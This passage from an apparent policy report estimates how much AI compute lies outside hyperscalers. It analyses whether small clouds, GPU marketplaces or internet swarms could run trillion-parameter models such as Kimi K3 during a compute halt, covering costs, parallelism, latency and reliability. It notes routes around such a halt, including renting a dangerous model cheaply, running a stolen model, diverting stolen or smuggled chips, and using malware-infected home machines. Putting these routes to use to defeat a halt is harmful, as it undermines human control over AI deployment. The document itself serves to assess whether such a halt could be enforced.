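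The narrow count is therefore between 0.3 million and 2 million H100-equivalents, or 1.5% to 10% of the world total. The low end assumes that nearly all the unnamed owners are large and that smuggled chips are in large sites. The high end assumes that half of the unnamed owners' chips and all the smuggled ones are in small clusters. About a million seems most likely, but only because it is well inside both limits. Adding the chips listed on GPU marketplaces would change these numbers little, since the broad count already includes most of them.

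If the narrow count has grown as fast as the total, it is now between 0.8 million and 5 million. It has probably grown more slowly, because large buyers take most of the newest equipment. In July 2026, Air Street Press counted 308,640 Grace-Blackwell GPUs (which Nvidia sells mainly in full racks) being installed and 1.66 million more in announced projects. The largest of those projects, HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia, plans to have up to 600,000.

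### Operations, memory and devices

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic capacity, so the same number of H100-equivalents can have very different amounts of memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, is the extreme case. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic capacity but 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024. These count as only 144,000 H100-equivalents but have as much memory as 1.16 million H100s.

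The table shows how much hardware makes up one million H100-equivalents for five types of chip.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Number of chips | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 6.7 million | 640 petabytes |
| A100 | 80 GB | 3.2 million | 250 petabytes |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1 million | 141 petabytes |
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 million | 80 petabytes |
| B200 | 180 GB | 0.4 million | 72 petabytes |

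This matters for the narrow count because small owners tend to have older hardware. University research gives an idea of the mix. Air Street Press projects that papers naming their chips will mention the A100 15,327 times in 2026, the H100 or H200 9,823 times, and Blackwell chips 902 times. If small clusters held a million H100-equivalents, half in A100s and half in H100s, they would have about 165 petabytes of memory, twice as much as a million H100s. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore understates the narrow stock's capacity to load models.

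Small clusters that still use A100s have plenty of memory but are falling further behind in speed. Counted in H100s, the world's total AI capacity is similar whether measured by memory bandwidth or arithmetic. All the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second from memory, according to Epoch AI, as much as 21 million H100s. But the newest chips also have much faster links to each other. On Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which takes memory and links into account, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for arithmetic. Much of the advantage comes from complete racks of new chips. At the end of 2025, the world had 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs, which made up about 40% of all AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*

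The number of devices also matters because a B200 is about eight times as fast as an A100 at arithmetic but has only a little over twice the memory, and every additional device needs power, cooling and a link to the others.

### Gaming cards, Macs and desktop AI machines

Neither count includes consumer hardware, and estimates of it are much rougher. If manufacturers ship about 30 million desktop graphics cards a year and owners keep each for five years, about 150 million are in use. If between a tenth and a fifth of those have 16 gigabytes of memory or more, there are 15 to 30 million such cards, with at least 240 to 480 petabytes of memory in total. These are round assumptions, and the result could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even so, these cards probably have more memory in total than all the AI accelerators in the narrow count.

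Researchers already use some of this hardware for AI. Air Street Press projects 6,557 mentions of the RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, in 2026 papers. It projects 998 for Apple's chips, twice as many as for AMD's.

Macs are useful for large models because the processor and the graphics unit share one pool of memory. A Mac with 128 gigabytes can hold a model that would otherwise need six 24-gigabyte graphics cards. But few buyers pay for that much memory. If Apple sells 20 million Macs a year and one in a hundred has at least 64 gigabytes, five years of sales would include a million such machines, with a combined memory of at least 64 petabytes. Desktop AI machines such as Nvidia's DGX Spark have 128 gigabytes each, but they are newer and more specialized. A hundred thousand of them would add 13 petabytes.

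Only a small part of this memory would be available to a swarm. The machine has to be on, its internet connection has to be good enough, and its owner has to agree:

available memory = total memory × share switched on × share well connected × share willing

If the total is 400 petabytes of memory, a third of the machines are on at any moment, and half of those have a good enough connection, about 67 petabytes are usable. If 1% of owners take part, about 0.7 petabytes are available, as much as on 8,000 H100s. If 10% take part, the figure is 80,000 H100s. The share of owners who would take part is the most uncertain of the three shares, and it could vary a hundredfold depending on what they would gain and what legal consequences they would face. Malware could use machines without their owners' consent, but it would not improve the machines' connections, and owners who play games would notice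 something using their graphics card.

In a data center, nearly all the chips are on and connected all the time, and one company can commit all of them. A small cloud with 8,000 H100s could match the total memory of that 1% of owners' chips without persuading anyone else to take part.

### How the stock would change during a long halt

Chips wear out slowly. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, and it notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed. If production stopped and a fraction f of the chips failed each year, the stock S₀ would shrink to this after t years:

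S(t) = S₀ (1 − f)^t

If 5% of the chips failed each year, 77% would still work after five years, and if 10% failed each year, 59% would. Operators could also combine working parts from broken servers. A government that ordered a halt of a few months could not count on failures to reduce capacity noticeably.

Owners often replace chips long before they fail, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. For example, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 GPUs within a year. It assumes that CoreWeave retired none in 2026, because customers still want the older generations. During a halt that also stopped chip production, owners would have even more reason to keep old chips running.

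If production continued, new chips would far outnumber failures. At the 2025 rate, factories would make 13 million H100-equivalents a year. With 29% going to buyers other than the hyperscalers, the broad count would gain 3.8 million a year and lose at most 0.6 million to failures, so it would grow by more than half in the first year. Production in 2026 was well above the 2025 rate. Orders would presumably collapse if the largest customers could not use the chips they bought, but manufacturers would then have a strong incentive to look for smaller customers.

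Small clusters might also get chips from the stopped data centers. The hyperscalers' 14 million H100-equivalents would be worth much less to their owners while idle, and some might be sold or stolen. If 1% ended up in small clusters, that would add 140,000 H100-equivalents, about half of the low estimate for the narrow count. This would be hard to prevent. Despite US export controls, smugglers moved about 3% of the world's AI compute into China in two years. The same fraction of the hyperscalers' chips would be over 400,000 H100-equivalents.

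## Can small clouds and GPU marketplaces run the largest models?

A small cloud company can run Kimi K3 today if it owns one server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight AMD MI355X GPUs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) presents a single server of either type as the easiest way to run the model. Running it on B200s takes at least two servers. Three H100 servers have enough memory, but the usual software needs four.

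Tensor parallelism makes a fourth server necessary because it gives every GPU an equal slice of each layer, so the number of GPUs has to divide both K3's 96 attention heads and its internal width of 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32, as the cloud company Hyperstack points out in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026). Sixteen H100s have too little memory and 24 does not divide 7,168 evenly, so the model needs 32. A pipeline could use three servers, each holding 31 of the 93 layers. By AMD's figures for the loaded model, that would put about 68 GB of weights on each 80 GB card and leave room for perhaps a million tokens of cache.

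### What each layout needs from its links

Inside one server, NVLink or AMD's equivalent carries all the traffic between GPUs. The server needs an outside link only to receive prompts and send answers, and an ordinary office connection could handle that.

Two servers in a pipeline need little more. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested K3 this way on 16 B200s (*Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, 2026). For each token, the first server sends the second the output of its last layer, plus summaries of earlier layers that K3's design lets later layers use. This is at most nine vectors of 7,168 numbers, or 129 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A network card that carries 100 gigabytes a second sends this in about a microsecond. Even 25-gigabit Ethernet takes only about 41 microseconds, which is negligible next to the time the GPUs spend on the token.

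The drawback is that a pipeline doesn't make a single answer any faster, and SemiAnalysis could not get speculative decoding to work with it. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights. This makes K3 about three times as fast for a single user.

Tensor parallelism across servers depends much more on the links between them. On July 28, 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, Hyperstack tried it with K3 on 32 H100s in four of its own servers, connected by plain Ethernet, the cheapest kind of network. The table compares its result with vLLM's measurements on Nvidia's GB300, where NVLink connects every GPU.

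| Hardware | Links between servers | Tokens per second, one user | Per GPU | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300 | NVLink | 111 | 13.9 | 331 |
| 16 GB300 | NVLink | 118 | 7.4 | 370 |
| 32 H100 (PCIe version) | Ethernet | 5.8 | 0.18 | not used |

The H100 cluster has four times as many GPUs as the smaller GB300 setup but runs at about a twentieth of the speed. It took 172 milliseconds per token. By a rough estimate, each GPU reads about 20 GB of weights per token, which takes this version of the H100 only about 10 milliseconds. If exchanges between the GPUs took up the rest of the time, each one lasted a little under a millisecond. That is quick for a message between servers, but each token needs about 186 exchanges, two for each layer.

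Hyperstack lists other handicaps. H100s have to unpack 4-bit weights before doing arithmetic on them, and in these servers NVLink joined each GPU to only one neighbor. A cluster with the better-connected version of the H100 and InfiniBand, the fast network that many AI clusters use, should therefore do considerably better, though it is hard to say how much better from a single test.

A speed of 5.8 tokens a second is enough for a person reading along, but slow for a reasoning model. Long documents would be a bigger problem. The server had set aside cache for only 140,352 tokens, although Hyperstack describes the full million-token context as intact. Even if each GPU had used all the memory left after loading the weights, there would have been room for only about 700,000 tokens.

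The links between GPUs affect speed even on the best hardware. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how the developers of SGLang, another popular program for running models, raised K3's single-user speed from 44 to 113 tokens a second by improving only the software. The largest part of the gain, about 28 tokens a second, came from faster exchanges between GPUs that NVLink already connected. With speculative decoding, SGLang reached about 423 tokens a second. SGLang is free to download, so a small operator can use these improvements without repeating the work.

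AMD reported no speed figures when it introduced its own single-server setup in July. Its engineers checked only that the model loaded and could work through a standard set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, with conversations limited to 16,000 tokens.

### Running a model and serving it efficiently

Kimi K3 can run on as few as eight GPUs, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators with fast links between all of them, a figure that SemiAnalysis repeats on its *Kimi K3* benchmark page. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends 64 because a larger group of well-connected GPUs serves the model more efficiently. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a sizing guide from a company that rents out GPUs, dismisses the advice as a footnote.

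Part of the gain comes from saving memory. Eight separate servers would hold eight copies of K3's experts, totaling 11.6 terabytes. If their 64 GPUs work as one group, with different experts on different GPUs, they need only one copy, which takes about 1.4 terabytes. That frees about 10 terabytes to cache more conversations.

More conversations also make better use of each expert. K3 sends every token to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so a batch of b conversations gives each expert, on average, this many tokens:

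tokens per expert = 16b / 896 = b / 56

Each time a GPU reads an expert from memory, the expert processes about one token in a batch of 64 conversations and about 90 in a batch of 5,000. The larger batch requires little more reading, so the ideal batch for a mixture-of-experts model is far larger than one server can hold.

SemiAnalysis replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on a single B300 server to measure how soon it ran out of cache space. A typical request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output. Total output rose until about eight sessions were running at once. Beyond that, the cache overflowed, and the server could reuse earlier work for fewer than 10% of the tokens, compared with 95% in principle. It spent its time reprocessing the same input.

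Eight agents per server is probably a low estimate by now. In that kind of setup, every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache. LMSYS describes a method that divides the cache among the GPUs instead, which lets eight GPUs store 7.9 times as much. Operators can also move parts of the cache to ordinary server memory. People asking short questions need much less cache than coding agents do, so a server could handle many more of them.

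Expert parallelism saves memory but puts a heavy load on the links. For large batches, SemiAnalysis gives the time that GPUs spend sending tokens to experts and back, relative to the time they spend computing:

communication time / computing time = (P × F) / (6 × m × B) × (1 − 1/E)

P is the number of bytes sent in both directions for each number in a token's vector, F is the operations per second of one GPU, m is the inner width of an expert (3,072 for K3), B is the bandwidth per GPU in bytes per second, and E is the number of GPUs. Suppose P is 3 and there are 64 GPUs, each performing 1,000 trillion operations a second, about the peak of an H100. With NVLink at 900 gigabytes a second, communication takes 18% as long as computing, and software can hide it by working on one batch while sending another. With a network card at 100 gigabytes a second, communication takes 1.6 times as long as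 computing, so the GPUs often wait. With 25-gigabit Ethernet, it takes about 50 times as long. Newer chips compute faster, so they need proportionally faster links.

Slow links hamper prefill less than decoding. LMSYS split K3's layers over eight GB300s as a pipeline and processed long prompts in chunks. The GPUs sent each chunk onward while computing the next, which hid 91% of the transfer time. At high load, this layout processed about 1.7 times as many prompt tokens as the one LMSYS compared it with. By keeping prefill and decoding on separate GPUs, LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens per second per GPU. That figure may include prompt tokens, which take much less work than output tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with the single-user speeds in the table, but it is almost 200 times the 13.9 tokens per second per GPU that a lone user gets from eight GB300s.

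Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour. With four users at once, they produced a total of 14 tokens a second, or about $1,270 per million tokens. Companies that hosted K3 at the time charged $15 per million output tokens. The server would have accepted up to 49 requests at once, so fuller use would have narrowed the gap, but a commercial service could hardly stay in business using such a cluster. Someone who wanted a dangerous model for one task could easily afford to rent one. Renting the machines, downloading the weights and starting the model took 52 minutes and cost about $55.

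A single rack of GB200s or GB300s meets Moonshot's recommendation, since it joins 72 GPUs through NVLink, but these rack-scale systems are harder to maintain. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that one faulty part can force an operator to take the whole rack out of service. Cloud companies need from nine hours to several days to get a rack working again after replacing its internal cabling. A small company without experienced technicians would struggle with this, especially if a halt cut it off from Nvidia's support.

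### How much an older chip costs the operator

Older chips trail newer ones by less than Hyperstack's result suggests when the model fits on both. SemiAnalysis compared H200s and B200s on Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which each have about a trillion parameters. At speeds of 30 to 90 tokens a second per user, the H200s cost 2.7 to 2.95 times as much per token. Most of the B200s' advantage came from computing in a 4-bit format. When SemiAnalysis ran them in the H200s' number format, their advantage shrank to roughly a tenth.

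For smaller models, old hardware can even be the cheapest choice. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates the cost of renting GPUs to run gpt-oss-120b, a model with 5.1 billion active parameters. At full use, a million output tokens cost $0.12 on A100s, $0.27 on H100s and $0.15 on B200s. The A100 and H100 speeds come from different software setups, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But customers still seem to find A100s worth renting. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, even though cloud companies listed 13% more of them.

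The main handicap of older GPUs is therefore that a replica of the largest models needs several servers, which then need good links.

### What neoclouds can run

Nanos and colleagues' survey for SemiAnalysis is the broadest public account of who rents out GPUs. It tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. The researchers tested 84 of them, which make up about 95% of the market by volume. The other 125 share the remaining 5%, so most GPU clouds are very small.

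Thirty-seven providers earned at least a bronze rating, the lowest the researchers recommend. Four of those are hyperscalers (Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon), which leaves 33 neoclouds and other companies that could still be running in case A. A bronze rating requires working clusters, though sometimes with poor network performance. Many of the failures would not matter to someone who only wanted to run K3. A provider could fail for lacking a security certificate, charging customers while their servers were down, or having sold all its capacity. Others failed for reasons that would matter, such as having only A100s or leaving direct transfers between GPUs and the network switched off.

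The companies range from firms with a few racks to CoreWeave, which runs about half a million GPUs. IREN, a former Bitcoin miner, had committed nearly 100,000 GPUs to current and future customers by late 2025, according to a passage from the survey in the forum post *NeoCloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. Other leading providers run shared clusters of 4,000 GPUs or more.

A cloud's size doesn't reliably show how good the links between its servers are. When SemiAnalysis tested IREN in March 2025, it found basic configuration errors that slow down traffic between servers, including the missing direct transfers. On many other clouds, the researchers rented a supposedly private group of two or four servers and could see other machines on the same InfiniBand network. This security flaw doesn't slow the network, but it suggests that many staff don't know InfiniBand well. Nanos and colleagues blame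 Nvidia's poor documentation.

Poor network links between servers hardly matter if the model fits on one server. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) estimates that the best clouds save customers 5% to 15% on large training runs compared with lesser ones at the same GPU price. For inference on single servers, the saving falls to almost nothing. If one server fails, software sends its requests to another. A copy of the model spread over four servers is more fragile, because it stops when any one of them fails.

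Several companies outside the hyperscalers were already selling access to K3 three days after Moonshot published the weights. SemiAnalysis lists Modal, Baseten, Morph, Fireworks, Together and DigitalOcean as K3 hosts on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to model hosts. Ornn reports that by September several popular open-weight models had between 18 and 22 hosts each. These numbers overstate the independent supply, because a host may rent its GPUs from a neocloud or a hyperscaler.

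A large neocloud can thus run many copies of the largest models. Its main constraint is that other customers have already reserved the hardware. The top-rated clouds had nearly $400 billion of signed contracts by late 2025. In theCUBE's *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos attributes much of the demand for GPUs, and the shortage of them, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Case A would free some of the reserved hardware, because the customers include Microsoft, which has an agreement with Nebius, and Anthropic, which signed one with CoreWeave in April 2026, as CIO Dive reports.

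Even without any cancellations, some capacity would be free, because top providers keep 2% to 6% of their servers idle as spares. In a cluster of 4,000 GPUs, that is 10 to 30 servers, each of which could hold a replica of K3 if it were a B300 server. In case B, the order would reach these companies directly, so none of this capacity would count.

Whether a small neocloud can run the largest models depends on which servers it bought and when. A single B300 or MI355X server can run K3 well for a handful of agents or a larger number of ordinary users. With B200s, the neocloud needs two servers and a modest network. With H100s, it needs four servers, and the model may produce a few tokens a second or many more, depending on the network. H100s and H200s were still the most common purchase among the customers Nanos and colleagues interviewed in 2025. Small clouds get newer chips too, but later.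 Hyperstack planned to offer B300s by the hour from August 2026 and private clusters of them from the fourth quarter. Small companies are currently limited by how many new servers they have, but this limit should ease as deliveries continue.

A stolen closed model could be harder to run. At 10 trillion parameters it would need three B300 servers, so the small cloud would again depend on its network, although splitting the model into a pipeline would keep the demands on the network modest.

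### What GPU marketplaces can run

Among GPU marketplaces, Salad rents out mainly gaming computers in people's homes, Prime Intellect mostly resells data-center servers, and Vast.ai, RunPod, io.net and Akash list both. A gaming computer can't run K3 on its own. Even one with eight 32 GB cards has only a sixth of the memory the weights require, and its owner could combine it with others only over the internet.

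Anyone who finds a full eight-GPU B300 server available on a marketplace can run K3 much as a small cloud would. Vast.ai offers ready-made setups for the model and names that server as sufficient hardware in *Kimi K3: Inside the First 3-Trillion-Class Open-Weight AI Model*. But a listed machine may be in poor condition. Customers told Nanos and colleagues that renting single machines on some marketplaces is like Russian roulette, because the GPU drivers, storage or internet connection may fail.

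Renting several servers that work together is harder. Hyperstack's four servers could run K3 together only because they shared a location and a private network, which is rarely true of machines from different owners. A renter can sometimes get several servers from one owner in one building, but then the marketplace is acting as a sales agent for a small cloud.

A marketplace may advertise far more GPUs than a customer could use. Nvidia's marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton, is an extreme case. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would connect developers to tens of thousands of GPUs, but when Nanos and colleagues got access months later, they found no cloud companies registered on it and had to bring their own machines. Elsewhere, most of the listed hardware is busy. At the occupancy Ornn found for A100s in September 2026, only about 100 of every 1,000 listed GPUs would be free, and those might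 not form complete servers.

The same chip can also appear on several lists. Nanos and colleagues found servers from Verda, a European neocloud, on Nvidia's Brev service, which seemed to get them through a third company, Shadeform. If all three companies advertised the same eight-GPU server, adding up their lists would give 24 GPUs. Such middlemen are common enough that the first edition of the survey gave brokers, platforms and aggregators their own categories, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. The broad and narrow counts avoid this problem because they start from chip sales.

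Resale also affects which machines would keep running during a halt. The researchers checked who owned the internet addresses of the machines they rented, and found that many small providers were using machines from Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. Customers might think these providers are independent of the hyperscalers, but their Oracle and Amazon machines would stop in case A, and their CoreWeave machines in case B.

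A marketplace can therefore supply the largest open-weight models one server at a time. The limit is the number of complete servers of the newest type that are free and belong to owners the halt does not reach. Trillion-parameter models are easier to host, because H200 and B200 servers can hold them too. If services like ChatGPT and Claude stopped, many of their users would immediately look for replacements, and the free servers would probably be gone within hours.

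## What limits a model split across machines on the internet?

A swarm could combine machines that a GPU marketplace can only rent out one by one. Ninety-three 24 GB gaming cards have 2.2 terabytes of memory in total, more than Kimi K3 needs. Their speed at producing text would depend on how often the machines have to wait for each other, how long each message takes to arrive and how much data it carries.

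Distance sets a minimum delay for each message. Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond (ms) in optical fiber, so a message between the US coasts takes at least 20 ms one way, and routers and home connections add to that. Reasonable estimates are 10 ms between homes in one region, 30 ms between distant cities and 50 ms for a swarm spread over several continents. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the bandwidth of home connections as 20 to 500 megabits a second.

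### Exchanges inside every layer

Under tensor parallelism, K3 needs about 186 exchanges between machines per token, and each takes at least one link delay because no machine can continue until it has the others' results. With four H100 servers in cities 30 ms apart, the exchanges alone would take 5.6 seconds per token. A pipeline across the same servers needs four hops, which take 0.12 seconds. The pipeline is faster because it waits on the network once per machine rather than at every layer.

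Gaming cards couldn't use tensor parallelism for K3. The model's dimensions allow at most 32 equal slices, and each of those would take up about 49 GB, which is more memory than a gaming card has.

Long prompts make the problem worse, because each exchange then carries data for every token of the prompt. Each machine sends nearly all of that data twice, once to combine the results and once to share the combined results. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, each machine sends more than 500 GB across all the exchanges, which takes over 11 hours at 100 megabits a second.

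Expert parallelism has the same problem. K3 has 92 expert layers with two exchanges in each, so every token needs 184 exchanges, which take 1.8 seconds at 10 ms each. The experts work on compressed vectors of 3,584 numbers, according to the model card on Dell's page. If each number takes three bytes for the round trip, 16 experts in 16 different homes exchange 172 kilobytes per layer with the machine that holds the token. At 100 megabits a second, that adds 1.3 seconds per token. Each layer also has to wait for the slowest of the 16 replies. If one reply in a hundred is late, about 15% of layers are delayed, or roughly 14 per token.

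Researchers who build swarms therefore use pipelines. Sun, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* that most of the field considers tensor parallelism impractical over long distances. Chen and colleagues' swarm software, BloomBee, uses tensor parallelism only between GPUs in the same machine.

### One token through 93 machines

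K3's weights average 16.8 GB per layer. A 24 GB or 32 GB card can hold only one layer, because two take up 33.6 GB. K3 would fit in the combined memory of 73 of the smaller cards or 55 of the larger ones, but only if some layers were split between machines. A pipeline of whole layers needs about 93 cards of either size. Each token then takes 93 hops, 92 from one layer to the next and one to send the new token back to the first machine.

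Chen and colleagues add up the time that a token spends at each machine and on each link. In slightly simplified form:

time per token = Σ ( cᵢ + λᵢ + Dᵢ / Wᵢ )

Here cᵢ is the computing time of machine i, λᵢ is the delay on its link to the next machine, Dᵢ is the number of bytes it sends over that link, and Wᵢ is the link's bandwidth in bytes per second.

Network delay adds the most time. Ninety-three hops take about 0.9 seconds per token at 10 ms each and about 4.6 seconds at 50 ms. Faster graphics cards or a better internet subscription would hardly reduce this delay.

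Computing takes much less time. For one token, a card reads 16 of its 896 experts and the layer's other weights, about 1.5 GB. A gaming card that reads 1,000 GB a second needs 1.5 ms for this, so all 93 cards together need 0.14 seconds. Moving data between the graphics card, main memory and the network card took about 3 ms per hop in a test by Chen and colleagues with larger messages, so it could add about 0.3 seconds over 93 machines.

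Routing can also double the delay. Sun and colleagues describe Petals as sending each machine's output back to the user's computer, which passes it on to the next machine. Each machine then adds a round trip, so 93 machines require 186 one-way trips. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023), the main paper on Petals, instead recommends that each machine send its output straight to the next one, with a copy to the user. The figures here assume direct links.

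### How attention residuals enlarge the messages

In most models, each hop between machines carries one vector per token, however deep the model is. For K3 that would be 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, or about 14 kilobytes, which takes 1.1 ms to send at 100 megabits a second.

But K3 uses attention residuals, which let a layer draw on the outputs of much earlier layers. An ordinary model adds every layer's output to one running total. In the method described in *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), the model groups its layers into blocks and keeps a separate total for each block, and every layer computes its own weighted mix of those totals. K3 has eight blocks, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) notes, so a layer mixes at most nine vectors: the token's original embedding, the totals of the finished blocks and the running total of the current block.

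A machine further down the pipeline needs all of these, so the message grows as the token moves through the model. If each block has 12 layers, except for a shorter last block, the first hop carries two vectors and each of the last eight forward hops carries nine, or 129 kilobytes. Over the whole pipeline, each token requires sending 492 vectors instead of 92, or 7.1 megabytes instead of 1.3. At 100 megabits a second, sending them takes 0.56 seconds instead of 0.11.

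*Attention Residuals* describes Moonshot's remedy, a cache that avoids sending the same block total to a machine twice. The cache saves traffic only when a machine handles several separate stretches of the model, so it doesn't help in the 93-card swarm, where a token passes through each machine once. Software could hide some of the extra time by sending the finished totals, which no longer change, ahead while the current layer is still computing, but the links would still have to carry the data.

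The table puts the three terms together for one conversation.

| Hardware and links | Link delay | Sending data | Computing | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 gaming cards, 10 ms, 100 megabits a second | 0.93 s | 0.56 s | 0.14 s | 1.6 s | 0.6 |
| 93 gaming cards, 50 ms, 100 megabits a second | 4.65 s | 0.56 s | 0.14 s | 5.4 s | 0.2 |
| 3 servers with eight H100s each, 30 ms, 1 gigabit a second | 0.09 s | 0.001 s | about 0.025 s | 0.12 s | about 8 |

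The computing time for the H100 servers is a guess, but it would have to be several times longer to change the conclusion. The three servers are fast enough for a person reading along, but the gaming cards are too slow even at 10 ms. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before it answers would take about 40 minutes on the three servers, 9 hours on the cards at 10 ms and 30 hours at 50 ms.

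### Long prompts

Bandwidth matters much more when the model reads a long prompt, because the vectors for all the prompt's tokens have to cross every link. At one vector per token, a 100,000-token prompt requires sending about 1.4 GB across each link, which takes nearly two minutes at 100 megabits a second. With attention residuals, the last links carry nine times as much, or 12.9 GB, which takes 17 minutes.

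If each machine processed the whole prompt before passing it on, these times would add up to almost 16 hours. The swarm has to cut the prompt into chunks so that all the links work at once, as LMSYS does with K3 inside a data center. With 100-token chunks, the first word of the answer would appear after about 18 minutes. Chunks also save memory. The block totals for a 128,000-token prompt take up 15 GB, according to *Attention Residuals*, but a 24 GB card that holds one K3 layer has only about 7 GB free.

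The slowest connection limits the speed of the whole pipeline, and home connections often upload more slowly than they download. One machine near the end of the pipeline with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second would increase the 17 minutes to almost an hour and a half. Bandwidth barely limits a model split between data centers. The busier of the two links between the three H100 servers carries seven vectors per token, or 10 GB for the whole prompt, which takes 80 seconds at 1 gigabit a second and 8 seconds at 10 gigabits a second.

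Coding agents reuse most of their input from one request to the next, so a swarm that keeps its caches can skip most of this work. For a typical request from SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions, the 93-card swarm would need about two minutes to process the new input and another 12 to generate the 444 tokens of output, which eight GB300s produce in four seconds. A task with 100 such requests would take the swarm almost a day.

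### When machines drop out

A pipeline stops if any machine in it stops. If each machine is up a fraction p of the time, and failures are independent, the chance that all N are up is p^N. For 93 machines that are each up 99% of the time, that chance is 39%. For three servers with the same reliability, it is 97%.

Spare copies help a great deal. If r machines hold each layer, the swarm works as long as at least one of them is up for every layer:

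chance that the swarm works = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^93

| Each machine is up | One card per layer (93) | Two per layer (186) | Three per layer (279) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 39% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 95% | 0.8% | 79% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.006% | 39% | 91% |

Doubling or tripling the number of cards is therefore enough if the owners are fairly reliable. But real failures often happen together, because a power cut or a provider's outage can take a whole region offline, and many owners want their graphics cards back on the same evenings. Each spare card also needs its layer loaded in advance, because downloading the layer's 16.8 GB takes 22 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

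When a machine drops out mid-answer, the swarm loses part of the conversation's cache, even if it has spare machines. If each of the 93 machines drops out once a week on average, the swarm loses one every 1.8 hours, or about five during a nine-hour answer. An answer that long would almost never finish if it had to restart from the beginning each time.

Borzunov and colleagues solved this problem for Petals by storing the conversation twice. Each server keeps the usual cache for its own layers, and the user's computer keeps a copy of the inputs it has sent to each server. When a server disappears, the user's computer picks another one that holds the same layers and sends it the stored inputs. The new server rebuilds the lost cache in one pass, while the other servers keep their caches and don't repeat any work.

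K3's attention residuals make the stored inputs large. After 20,000 tokens, the inputs to one of the last layers come to 2.6 GB, which takes three and a half minutes to send. Backing up the cache would involve much less data. At that length, it takes up only about 12 MB in each of the 24 layers where it grows. By LMSYS's figures, each of the other layers holds a fixed-size state of about 6 MB. Every new token overwrites that state, so a spare would need a snapshot every few hundred tokens, plus the inputs since the last one. Data-center software for K3 already takes such snapshots, though to reuse prompts rather than to survive failures. Recovery would then take seconds or perhaps a minute, so dropouts would slow the swarm but need not stop it.

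### What the remedies can do

Swarm developers have several ways to make up for slow links. Some make a single conversation faster, while others only let the swarm handle more conversations at once. The table gives rough results for K3 at 10 ms per hop and 100 megabits a second, ignoring dropouts and software overhead.

| Change to the 93-card swarm | Seconds per token in each conversation | Conversations at once | Total tokens per second |
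|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One large batch | 59 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Separate micro-batches | 1.6 | 100 | about 60 |
| Compression that halves the data | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Speculative decoding, code | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Speculative decoding, creative writing | 2.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weights at 2.5 bits, 47 cards | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 16 desktop machines with 128 GB instead | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 |

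Batching works well inside a data center but badly over the internet. The conversations in a batch of 100 share the link delays, but the batch also sends 100 times as much data over every link. Each machine has to wait for the whole batch to arrive before it can start, so every conversation slows to one token a minute.

Micro-batches avoid most of that waiting. The swarm splits the batch into small groups and sends them through the pipeline one after another, so that each machine works on one group while the previous group is still traveling. Once enough groups are on their way, the slowest step determines the total output, and the sum of all the steps no longer matters:

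tokens per second ≤ 1 / max( cᵢ , Dᵢ / Wᵢ )

In this formula, cᵢ and Dᵢ are again for one token. Chen and colleagues also count the link delay as part of the slowest step, which is cautious because a link can carry many messages at once. For K3, the slowest steps are the last links, which take about 10 ms to send 129 kilobytes. That limits the whole swarm to 97 tokens a second and would leave the graphics cards idle 85% of the time. Memory is not the main constraint, since one card with 7 GB free can hold the caches of about 100 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. At full load, 93 homes would together produce slightly fewer tokens a second than the 111 that one user gets from eight GB300s.

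None of this helps someone who is waiting for a single answer, because a conversation's next token can't start until the previous one is finished. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and aim BloomBee at work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large sets of documents. Such a swarm could work reasonably well for a task that splits into many independent parts, but not for a long chain of reasoning.

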